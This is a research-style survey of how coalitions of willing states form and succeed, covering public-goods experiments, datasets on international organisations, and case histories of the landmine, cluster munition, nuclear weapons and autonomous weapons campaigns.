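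Most coalitions of the willing don't give every volunteer a veto. A state that dislikes the Proliferation Security Initiative can stay away without stopping the others. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, a working paper by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, players who joined a coalition were bound at once, with no later vote. Partial coalitions formed regularly under this rule.

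The experiment involved 500 students in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 100 units, at a cost that rose steeply with the amount given. Everyone would have done best if each had given 50 units, though a selfish player would have given only 5. The groups played under five different rules.

| Rule | Average coalition | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | none | 12.3 |
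| Members must give what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members must give half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose a minimum, and the lowest binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part in setting the minimum | 10 | 22.1 |

Small coalitions with strict rules did no better on average than no coalition, though they had a slight advantage in the later rounds. In theory, asking less of members should have attracted six of them, but it attracted about three. Coalitions grew only when the members set the terms themselves, and the larger ones agreed on less demanding terms relative to what would have been best for their members. This counts against the strategy of Downs and colleagues, in which keen founders write strict rules and admit others later. The strategy may still work where a coalition has something to offer or withhold, which these coalitions did not.

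The size of the coalition in one round also had no significant effect on whether a player joined in the next, so there was no sign of a snowball effect.

In a later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm concluded that voluntary coalitions are less effective than forcing everybody to take part. Among states, though, a voluntary coalition may be the best available option. Changing its voting rule may not help much, since *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with two kinds of majority voting and found no significant difference in overall welfare.

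### A committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), by Damon Centola and colleagues, is more encouraging for campaigners. The researchers formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Players met in pairs and earned a little money when they both gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to insist on a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, the others usually switched, but smaller minorities mostly failed to change the name.

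How large a committed minority must be to win depends on the circumstances. In the computer simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a committed minority of more than 25 per cent always won quickly and one below 19 per cent never did. Between those figures, the outcome depended on what the rest of the population was like.

A quarter of the UN's members is 48 states, and it would be easy to find 48 that have never wanted a nuclear weapon. Their commitment would not tip the rest, because the incentives are different. Nobody in Centola's groups cared which name won. They wanted to match their partners, so each person who switched gave the others a reason to follow. But if a rival gives up its nuclear weapons, keeping your own may become more valuable. The same goes for a technology that gives an advantage to whoever continues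 to develop it.

Centola's groups also had no committed defenders of the existing convention, whereas weapons usually have some, such as generals, manufacturers and anxious voters. In another simulation, from *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, a committed minority could tip a population only while the group committed to the opposite view was small. Once that opposing group passed a critical size, the tipping point disappeared and extra campaigners won only gradual gains.

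Centola's result is more relevant where governments want to do what others do, for instance when they choose a common technical standard or a way to report accidents. It may also apply to stigma, if officials mind being the last to defend a practice. But the people who insisted on the new name were following instructions, and they lost very little by being out of step. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that real pioneers often put themselves at a disadvantage by moving early, even when everybody has reason to want the change.

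### From students to states

These games are good evidence of how incentives work among equals. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, contributions fell by almost half, and differences between the players are unlikely to explain such a large drop. It's much harder to say how far the results apply to governments.

States are very unequal. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a version of Milinski's game in which players started with between €20 and €60, but even the richest could not pressure the poorest. None of the coalitions in these experiments could penalise outsiders either. The results are therefore a fair test of a coalition that relies on goodwill and example, but not of a club like the one Nordhaus proposed.

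A player also decides alone, while a minister answers to a cabinet, a parliament and voters, which could make governments even less willing than students to proceed unless everyone joins. Kosfeld and colleagues mention Robert Hill, then Australia's environment minister, who doubted in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol could succeed after the United States withdrew. But other governments went ahead, and the treaty entered into force in 2005. Ministers may resent free riders as much as students do and still decide that a partial agreement is worthwhile.

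The experiments are probably too optimistic because they leave out secrecy. Milinski's players could see what everyone had paid after each round, and a player who had joined one of the binding coalitions could not cheat. But a government can sign a ban on biological weapons and secretly keep a laboratory running. Willing governments may then hesitate, for fear that only they will comply.

The players risked nothing worse than going home with little or no money. Governments facing a catastrophe might try harder to prevent it, but they might also refuse to give up a weapon they think protects them from conquest. No ethical experiment could put people in that position. The players could also learn from failure, which may be impossible with an existential risk. In Kosfeld's first version, average contributions rose from 9.8 points in the first round to 15.3 in the eighteenth, after many failed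 votes.

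## What the statistics on organisations and treaties show

To study how real institutions came about, political scientists have listed hundreds of international organisations and treaties and recorded who designed them, who joined and whether they lasted. Experiments can show how people respond to a rule, but not how these institutions came about.

### Who designs new organisations

The best figures on the role of international agencies come from *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012). For this paper, the political scientist Tana Johnson and her co-author Urpelainen drew a random sample of 180 organisations whose members are governments from a standard directory, the *Yearbook of International Organizations*. They sorted the sample by what the staff of older organisations did while governments designed each new one. In 65 cases governments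 worked alone, as they did on the International Monetary Fund. In 81 the staff provided support services for the negotiations, and in the other 34 the staff had a real say in the design.

The last two groups together make up about 65 per cent of the sample. *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of Johnson's 2014 book *Organizational Progeny*, also breaks the figure down by period. Governments alone designed every sampled organisation founded before 1945. Officials helped design about 40 per cent of those founded in the late 1940s, and between 55 and 80 per cent in each decade since.

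The 65 per cent figure covers any part in an organisation's design, including cases where officials only serviced the negotiations, so it does not show that agencies start most new organisations. The researchers had clear evidence in only 19 per cent of cases that officials had a real say. That is probably an underestimate, because they put doubtful cases in the support group. But even where officials had a real say, the organisation may not have been their idea. Johnson found that governments had some part in every case, if only to approve what officials had already done.

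The figures are even less useful for studying small groups of states. The International Monetary Fund and the Commonwealth of Independent States get the same code because governments alone designed both. But 45 countries negotiated the Fund, while Russia, Belarus and Ukraine led the creation of the Commonwealth.

Officials were more involved when a new organisation needed specialist knowledge. Johnson and Urpelainen measured this need by searching each directory entry for words that suggest technical work, such as "satellite" and "scientific", or a place for governments to talk, such as "forum" and "minister".

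| Expertise needed | Governments alone | Officials in support | Officials with a real say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (39 organisations) | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| Ordinary (102) | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High (39) | 23% | 56% | 21% |

Most of the difference is between organisations that only host discussions and all the others. Officials had a real say slightly less often in highly technical organisations than in ordinary ones.

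Johnson and Urpelainen explain the pattern with a model. A shock, such as an epidemic, creates a problem that no existing organisation can handle well, and a group of governments wants a new one. The governments can do nothing, design it themselves and risk doing so badly, or ask the staff of an existing organisation for help. The staff know how such bodies work, but they may not make the effort a good design requires if the new organisation would take over their own programmes. Governments can therefore offer the staff discretion over the design, which makes use of their knowledge and gives them a reason to do the work properly.

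The model implies that when the work is burdensome to them, officials who dislike a proposed change may get more freedom the more they dislike it, because governments have to offer them something in return for their help. In 1993 rich donor countries wanted a single body to replace the AIDS programmes of six UN agencies. All six agencies objected. The donors threatened to cut off funding but couldn't do without the agencies' knowledge and contacts, so they let the agencies design the new body, UNAIDS.

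Officials who are more ambitious than governments get less freedom, since they will do the work anyway. The UN Environment Programme had successfully promoted a pollution agreement for the Mediterranean and wanted similar ones for every region. When it turned to the Caribbean, the Reagan administration cut its funding, and the resulting 1983 convention lacked the specific targets the staff had wanted.

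This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an agency will lead, because governments have most reason to restrain the keenest officials. The model also assumes that the demand for a new organisation comes from governments, so it explains how officials gain influence once that demand exists, but not whether they can create it. Johnson and Urpelainen accept that experts inside an agency might create it, but leave the question to later research.

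Johnson also limits her theory to subjects that governments don't regard as vital to their security or survival. In *Looking beyond States* (2013), she found that officials took part more often when states needed expertise and when the subject was further from such concerns. Advanced weapons and engineered viruses are highly technical but also close to national security, so the first finding suggests that officials would take part more often and the second suggests less often. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, thinks Johnson is too quick to exclude security, and suspects that international organisations had some quiet influence on the landmine ban. But he doubts that states are losing control, because they can still cut an organisation's funding, turn to another forum or replace the people in charge.

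### Clubs without treaties

Many coalitions of the willing never become organisations in the legal sense. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) counts 149 groups of three or more states that have explicit shared expectations and repeated meetings of senior representatives, but neither a treaty nor a secretariat. The earliest is the Concert of Europe, which began in 1815, and the list includes the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative. The number of these groups has grown quickly since the 1980s, whereas the number of formal organisations levelled off in the 1990s.

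Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, use a looser definition, based on whether the founding agreement is legally binding, and count 217 informal bodies between 1815 and 2010. By 2005, such bodies made up about a third of all active international organisations.

Security is the main concern of 32 per cent of the informal groups that Vabulas and Snidal found, but of only 4 per cent of formal organisations. An informal group lets governments cooperate without giving up control or leaving many written records. Roger and Rowan report that governments tend to choose informal bodies for problems that are sensitive or change quickly, and formal ones when members have more opportunity to cheat. Leaders of powerful states may also choose informality to bypass political opponents at home. All of these conditions would apply to a dangerous new technology. The easiest group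 to set up would therefore be an informal one without inspectors, even though the temptation to cheat would make inspectors necessary.

Informal groups are usually smaller than formal organisations, with an average of 24 members against 37. The eight countries of the old G8 belong to the most groups, between 47 and 59 each, while most small and poorer countries belong to between 10 and 20. The growth of informal groups is therefore no sign that small states are taking the lead.

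Vabulas and Snidal also recorded what had become of the 149 groups by 2017.

| Outcome | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Added a secretariat | 21 | 14% |
| Adopted a treaty | 4 | 3% |
| Did both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

The closest evidence in these statistics on whether informal groups become permanent institutions is the number that have become fully formal organisations. Only 11 have, including the Arctic Council, and they took more than 20 years on average. More may follow, since the groups that are still informal are only 19 years old on average, but most governments seem content to leave them as they are. A group can also gain a treaty and a secretariat without gaining members, so the 11 are not necessarily examples of small coalitions that grew.

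Scholars disagree about whether the spread of such groups is good. *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (Faude and Karlsrud, 2025) describes two trends that reinforce each other. One is drift, in which the rules of formal organisations stay the same while the world changes, and so have less and less effect. In 2024, for example, the UN Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed fewer resolutions than in any year since 1991. The other is that governments, officials and private groups are creating many cheaper and less formal bodies, from the G20 to vaccine partnerships.

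Optimists see this as adaptation, because the new bodies fill gaps that deadlocked organisations leave, often work alongside them and give non-Western countries more of a voice. Pessimists think that powerful states use the new bodies to escape scrutiny, and that the old organisations are turning into service providers for small clubs. Faude and Karlsrud expect the answer to differ by field. Even optimists concede that loose bodies work poorly when states have strongly opposed interests, good reason to cheat and a fair chance of not getting caught. A ban on a militarily useful technology would face all three difficulties.

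### Depth against membership

The formal models suggested that a small group can agree on more than a large one, and that founders who start small may get deeper cooperation. If so, there is a trade-off between how many members an agreement has and how deeply they cooperate. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, tested this reasoning with a bargaining model rather than data. He found that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In many kinds of problem, it disappears if members can set their policies at different levels.

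If members could have different carbon prices, for example, South Africa could join a climate agreement at $18 a tonne, which Nordhaus thought it would accept, while the European Union charged more. But a ban on making a lethal virus can't be looser for reluctant members.

The data are mixed on whether deeper treaties attract fewer members. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and argued that depth has several components, including how specific the obligations are and whether anyone monitors them. More specific obligations tended to reduce the number of ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, and offers of assistance increased participation. The researchers concluded that negotiators don't necessarily have to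 weaken a treaty to attract members.

Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, reached a less encouraging result with similar data. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000, and found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification, as did constitutions that require a legislative supermajority to approve a treaty. The two studies measure how demanding a treaty is in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

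Both studies are also limited because negotiators usually have some idea of what other governments will accept, and can remove a clause that would drive them away before anyone signs. The strict clauses that survive may be the ones that deterred few countries. Strict proposals could therefore strongly discourage countries from joining, even if strictness and membership are only weakly linked among finished treaties.

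Ratification is also weak evidence of how states behave. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trading system, distinguishes what members promise from how much they change their conduct, which in trade means how much more they buy and sell. A treaty may look deep because its text is demanding, even though its members ignore it.

Research on regional trade deals gives some support for starting small. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups find it harder to agree on deep cooperation in their initial agreement because their members want different things. They do not expect this trade-off between size and depth in follow-up agreements. This fits the idea that a group should settle its main rules while it is small. In trade, however, outsiders lose something by staying out.

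### Whether treaties work

The widest survey of treaty results is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

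Trade and finance are also the fields where members can most easily exclude a country that breaks the rules, so the result is consistent with Nordhaus's argument for clubs. In other fields, Hoffman and colleagues found that a means of enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that might make treaties more effective. If Bernauer and colleagues are right that enforcement clauses deter few countries, negotiators may be giving them up too readily.

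The synthesis is also somewhat encouraging for campaigners, because treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing norms and expectations than through slow legal processes. But it did not compare treaties started by campaigns with those started by great powers or universal conferences, so it doesn't show which start is best.

It also measures success against what each treaty set out to do, which is an awkward standard for existential risks. A treaty that halves the number of dangerous laboratories may have an obvious effect and still leave an unacceptable risk. Another might prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen once in two centuries, but a study covering twenty years would probably find no effect.

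### Alive, dead or merely open

Lasting a long time is less impressive than it sounds, because most organisations survive. Vabulas and Snidal cite figures from the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni showing that 34 per cent of 528 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2015 had died by the end of that period. Only 13 per cent of the informal groups in Vabulas and Snidal's study had died, but the comparison is skewed in their favour because most of them are younger and have had less time to fail.

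Many of the organisations that survive do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined whether international economic organisations were really active. About half were working, a tenth were essentially dead, and nearly two-fifths were "zombies", her term for organisations that kept up some operations but made no progress towards their goals. Those that stayed active tended to be able to attract capable staff and to have some freedom to make policy.

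A secretariat can therefore help an organisation survive in two ways. Capable staff can keep it useful, but staff also have jobs to protect and may keep it open when it is useless. Informal groups have no permanent staff to do either. For a coalition that hopes to control a danger for decades, becoming a zombie might be worse than closing, because governments could still point to it as proof that somebody was dealing with the problem.

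### The coalitions nobody counted

All of these figures leave out most failures. Johnson's sample comes from organisations listed in the directory in 2008, so it omits any that had already disappeared from it and every proposal that never produced an organisation. Treaty datasets include only treaties that governments concluded. Vabulas and Snidal warn that their list may favour groups that are large, well established or easy to find online. Books and campaign histories probably leave out even more failures, since few people write about coalitions that gave up soon after forming.

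The list of international organisations that most researchers use, compiled by the Correlates of War project, includes only bodies that states founded by treaty. Roger and Rowan point out that this excludes informal groups and organisations that other organisations created, such as the UN Environment Programme. These are the bodies on which the claim about small beginnings most needs evidence. When Roger and Rowan repeated three well-known studies with informal groups included, the results changed to varying degrees.

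An invented example shows how much the missing failures could matter. Suppose small coalitions made 200 attempts to build an institution and succeeded 20 times, while universal negotiations made 10 attempts and succeeded 5 times. Of the 25 resulting institutions, 80 per cent began with small coalitions, so a historian could truthfully write that institutions usually start small. But universal negotiations were five times as likely to succeed, with a success rate of 50 per cent compared with 10 per cent for small coalitions. A foundation deciding what to fund needs to know the chances of success, but the datasets mostly describe institutions that exist.

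The error could also be in the opposite direction. Small coalitions may take on problems that universal talks have already failed to solve, in which case a low success rate would reflect harder problems rather than a worse method. Or their organisers may choose easy problems so that they have results to show.

A fair count would have to begin with proposals for new institutions, before looking at what became of them. Researchers could take a period such as the 1990s and search diplomatic archives, newspapers and foundations' grant files for every serious proposal. They would need to include those from great powers and universal conferences as well as from small coalitions, campaigns and agencies. For each proposal, they would record whether a crisis had just occurred, whether a great power supported it at the start, and how far apart governments' interests were. They would then have to follow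 it for at least twenty years, because informal groups take so long to become formal, and check whether the states that created the danger joined and changed their behaviour.

No existing dataset separates existential risks from other subjects, and a fair count would probably find only a few dozen attempts to deal with them. That is too few to separate the effect of a coalition statistically from that of a crisis or a powerful backer, particularly since the last two were often present in the same attempt.

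## Case histories: treaties led by campaigners and smaller states

Datasets can show which states belong to a treaty but rarely why they joined, so this section follows a few treaties from the beginning. People who favor starting treaties with a small group of willing states often cite the ban on antipersonnel landmines, which went from a proposal to 122 signatures in fourteen months without a great power leading it or a sudden crisis prompting it. Campaigners later used the same method to seek bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and some now want to use it for autonomous weapons.

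### From Geneva to Ottawa

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, which may be decades after the war in which it was laid. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups, several of which cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

Governments could already discuss mines under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus. They met in Vienna in 1995 to revise the rules on mines but failed to agree, and in Geneva in May 1996 they settled on tighter restrictions instead of a ban. For example, mines would have to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, but governments could put off that rule for nine years.

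Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty took part and another 24 attended as observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised most of them by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997, although nobody had negotiated one yet.

Austria supplied a draft, and a core group of smaller states, including Norway and South Africa, steered the talks in close contact with the campaigners. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle a dispute. The United States arrived late with demands that included an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until its demands were met. The other governments refused them and adopted a complete ban. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

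The organisers had some luck. Elections in Britain and France in the spring of 1997 brought in governments that supported the ban, giving it the timely backing of two mine producers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The United States was also a half-hearted opponent. It had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and in 1994 President Clinton had called for their eventual elimination. The case shows that middle powers can complete a treaty without a great power in charge, but they never had to overcome great powers determined to stop them.

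### Why strict rules attracted so many

The method is to leave a forum where any state can block agreement, let the willing states write strict rules, and rely on stigma to put pressure on the rest. Stigma works better with a complete ban, which is easy to explain and makes any use of the weapon scandalous. If the treaty had allowed an exception for Korea, other armies would have claimed similar exceptions.

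According to the formal models, though, this should have produced a small coalition. The treaty did not penalize outsiders, and in the experiments by Dannenberg and colleagues, coalitions with strict rules attracted few members. Mines are different because a government that gives them up mostly protects its own people. A farmer in Mozambique is safer when Mozambique's army stops laying mines, whatever the Indian army does. A state that gains more from its own restraint than it loses has no reason to free ride.

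Giving up antipersonnel mines also seemed to require little sacrifice at the time. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study in which military officers reviewed past wars and found little evidence that the mines had decided them. Many of the states that signed the treaty had no use for mines, and members with mined land could ask richer members for help clearing it.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, explain how a position that a few governments hold can become widely accepted. A norm is a shared standard of how a state ought to behave. At first its promoters have to persuade governments one at a time, often by changing how people see the issue. Landmine campaigners, for example, turned a technical matter of arms control into one of injured children. If enough states accept the norm, a cascade begins.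 Governments then adopt it largely because others have, to look respectable abroad and avoid embarrassment, even if their own voters hardly care. In the final stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, slightly more than the quarter Centola found in his online groups. They counted about 60 supporters of the mine ban by May 1997, roughly a third of states, and the rush to sign followed. But they also thought it mattered which states joined, and suggested Britain and France may have been critical because both produced mines. Those two governments began supporting the ban at about the time the total reached a third, so the landmine case can't show whether the number of states or the support of producers made the difference. The nuclear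 ban is a better test because at least a third of states have joined it, but none that produce nuclear weapons.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change behaviour even when the strongest states refuse to join, because it sets a public standard and outsiders then have to justify departing from it. The great powers also could not easily dismiss the mine ban as somebody else's rule, because it built on a principle they already accepted, that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers. The United States, the most striking example, never signed the treaty but laid almost no antipersonnel mines in the two decades after it, and in 2014 President Obama promised not to use them outside Korea.

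However, the American ban on exports came five years before the treaty. The same public revulsion may have produced both, in which case the treaty deserves less credit. Because the United States has not joined, its restraint also depends on who is president. Donald Trump loosened the limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the second Trump administration reversed them again, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The campaign's latest survey also cites visual evidence that US forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, although the treaty does not cover those.

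### What changed on the ground

The best evidence for the treaty is its members' record of destroying stockpiles and clearing mined land. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the campaign's yearly survey, the *Landmine Monitor*. Since the 1990s, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 have cleared all the mined land they knew of. Of the 162 current members, 157 report that they have no stockpile. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and is not neutral, but a government that falsely declared its stocks empty would take a considerable risk.

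Destroying stockpiled mines goes well beyond what states would have done anyway. An army that no longer expects to use its mines can leave them in a warehouse, while destroying them costs money and means they can't be used later.

The record is weaker among states outside the treaty. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines. Now 15 do or keep the option open, all of them non-members, and Human Rights Watch lists India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea as apparently active producers. Open trade in the mines had almost stopped by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed, and stayed rare until the American shipments to Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia all used mines in the latest reporting period. The *Monitor* has named only a handful of governments laying new mines in most years since 1999, so the scale of use has changed more than the number of users,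 above all in Ukraine.

Casualties recorded by the *Monitor* fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, then rose to 19 a day in 2025. The 2025 total of 6,929 was the highest since 2020. These figures include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, so they don't directly measure the effect of the mine ban. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half of the 2025 total. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributes the Syrian increase to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government, which means that many of them are stepping on mines left over from the war.

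Countries that have joined the treaty still face danger from old mines and from mines used by armed groups. Casualties occurred in at least 54 countries and areas, 39 of which are parties to the treaty. Armed groups in Colombia, Mali and elsewhere make their own mines and cannot join the treaty, which is open only to states.

Partial success against landmines is still worthwhile because each mine an army destroys can no longer injure anybody, even if Russia lays a million more. Partial success is much less useful against a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions of people after a single decision.

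### The first countries to leave

Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off on landing and remain in the ground like mines. When members of the conventional weapons convention couldn't agree on strong rules, Norway launched separate talks in 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin the following year. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*, cites the ban as an example of states bypassing the consensus rule.

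In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament had approved the withdrawal in July 2024. Lithuanian ministers argued that a country next to Russia needed every available means of defence, and that Russia had never joined the treaty and was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. The withdrawal also put Lithuania in the same position as Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, which had never joined.

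Next, in March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose their weapons. They also promised to keep obeying the laws of war and protecting civilians. Finland followed, its parliament voting 157 to 18 to withdraw. By February 2026 all five countries had left.

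According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland's planned purchase alone equals more than a quarter of all the mines that treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

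Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because withdrawal takes six months and a country at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty does not allow suspension, least of all during a war, and that Ukraine is violating it by making and using mines, some of them dropped from drones. Ukraine has not stopped, though the legal argument against it is strong, since a rule about weapons would be of little use if it lapsed whenever fighting began.

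The treaty's defenders also point out that countries are still joining, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga in the latest reporting period. Lebanon is a better example than the other two, which were never likely to lay mines. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine campaign, stresses that Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. She calls the withdrawals "dangerous steps backward" but denies that they define the treaty.

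The more serious disagreement is about whether antipersonnel mines work. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023, and officers in neighbouring countries concluded that mines are effective. The treaty's defenders can answer that antivehicle mines, which it permits, accounted for much of that effect, and that antipersonnel mines will later maim the people they were supposed to protect. A government that fears invasion may accept both points and still want antipersonnel mines.

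Eight parties to the mine ban treaty had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left, and Ukraine is laying mines in violation of its obligations. Only Norway and Belarus remain in good standing, and Belarus is Russia's ally. Norway's decision to stay shows that a border with Russia does not by itself make a state leave. Still, the pattern is evidence against the view that the norm had reached internalization, the final stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's model, because most of these countries kept to it only until mines looked useful.

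### The nuclear ban

Campaigners and smaller states used the same method to achieve the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which covers a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, borrowed much of its approach from the landmine campaign. From 2013, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, which shifted attention away from deterrence and the balance of arsenals. The UN General Assembly then called a negotiating conference at which no state had a veto.

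On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty, which entered into force in January 2021, bans the development, testing, possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons.

The nuclear weapons ban received 122 votes, which happens to be the number of states that signed the mine ban in Ottawa. The Ottawa signatories included mine producers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations on the nuclear ban, and the United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. Almost every state that voted in favour had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was promising little new.

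The treaty now has 75 members (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026). That is 39 per cent of UN member states, more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point. No cascade has followed, and the treaty has gained only two members since September 2024. This suggests that in 1997 the support of producers mattered more than the number of members, and that campaigners should focus on which governments they can win over rather than on the total.

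Supporters argue that the treaty also gives disarmament campaigners a legal standard to cite, makes banks and pension funds less willing to invest in weapons makers, and prepares for a time when a nuclear power is ready to disarm. Its members insist that it complements the older nuclear treaties, and VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that they repeated this point at the conference.

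At that conference Melissa Parke, who heads the anti-nuclear campaign, cited as evidence that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and that France had extended compensation to victims of its own tests. The publicity may have contributed to both, but British veterans had been campaigning for decades, and France has had a compensation law since 2010. Even if the treaty deserves some credit, these measures concern tests that ended long ago, and neither country has given up a warhead because of them.

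One argument against the treaty is that nuclear-armed states are strengthening their arsenals. All nine are modernising their forces, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's stockpile rose from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. NATO governments object that the treaty has no worked-out system for verifying disarmament. They also argue that public pressure works only on democracies, so the treaty's success could leave Russia, China and North Korea as the last countries with nuclear weapons. The stigma against nuclear weapons may be weakening among American allies. Germany and Norway sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings but not to the third, in 2025.

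None of this proves that the treaty has no effect, because nobody knows how large the arsenals would be without it. It may also help stop nuclear weapons from spreading, since a member that later wanted to build a bomb, or host another country's, would have to withdraw publicly with a year's notice. But the countries where politicians talk most seriously about doing either, such as South Korea and Poland, have not joined.

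The review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a video message urging every remaining country to ratify, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The 75 members took part, along with 26 states that had signed but not ratified, and 46 more states came as observers. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it.

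The members agreed on a programme to help people harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions. The UN will run it, matching affected communities with offers of aid from governments and other donors. The members put off creating a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land, but promised to keep working on one. In their declaration, they called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine. They also warned about artificial intelligence in the systems that command nuclear forces and detect attacks, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The members can carry out the aid programme by themselves, but everything else depends on governments that did not attend.

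### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely doesn't count. Autonomous weapons are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival by themselves. They matter here because the campaign against them follows the landmine model and some of the strongest military powers want to keep them.

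Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has campaigned since 2013 for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and limits on the rest. For most of that time, governments have discussed these weapons under the same conventional weapons convention where they failed to ban mines.

By the autumn of 2026 most states supported the campaign. In September 2025, 42 countries had declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North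 Korea and Belarus as the five that voted against. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because a government can favour talks without wanting them to produce one. Midway through the convention's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Antena 3 names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the arms-producing countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also reports that European and NATO states were open to a new protocol.

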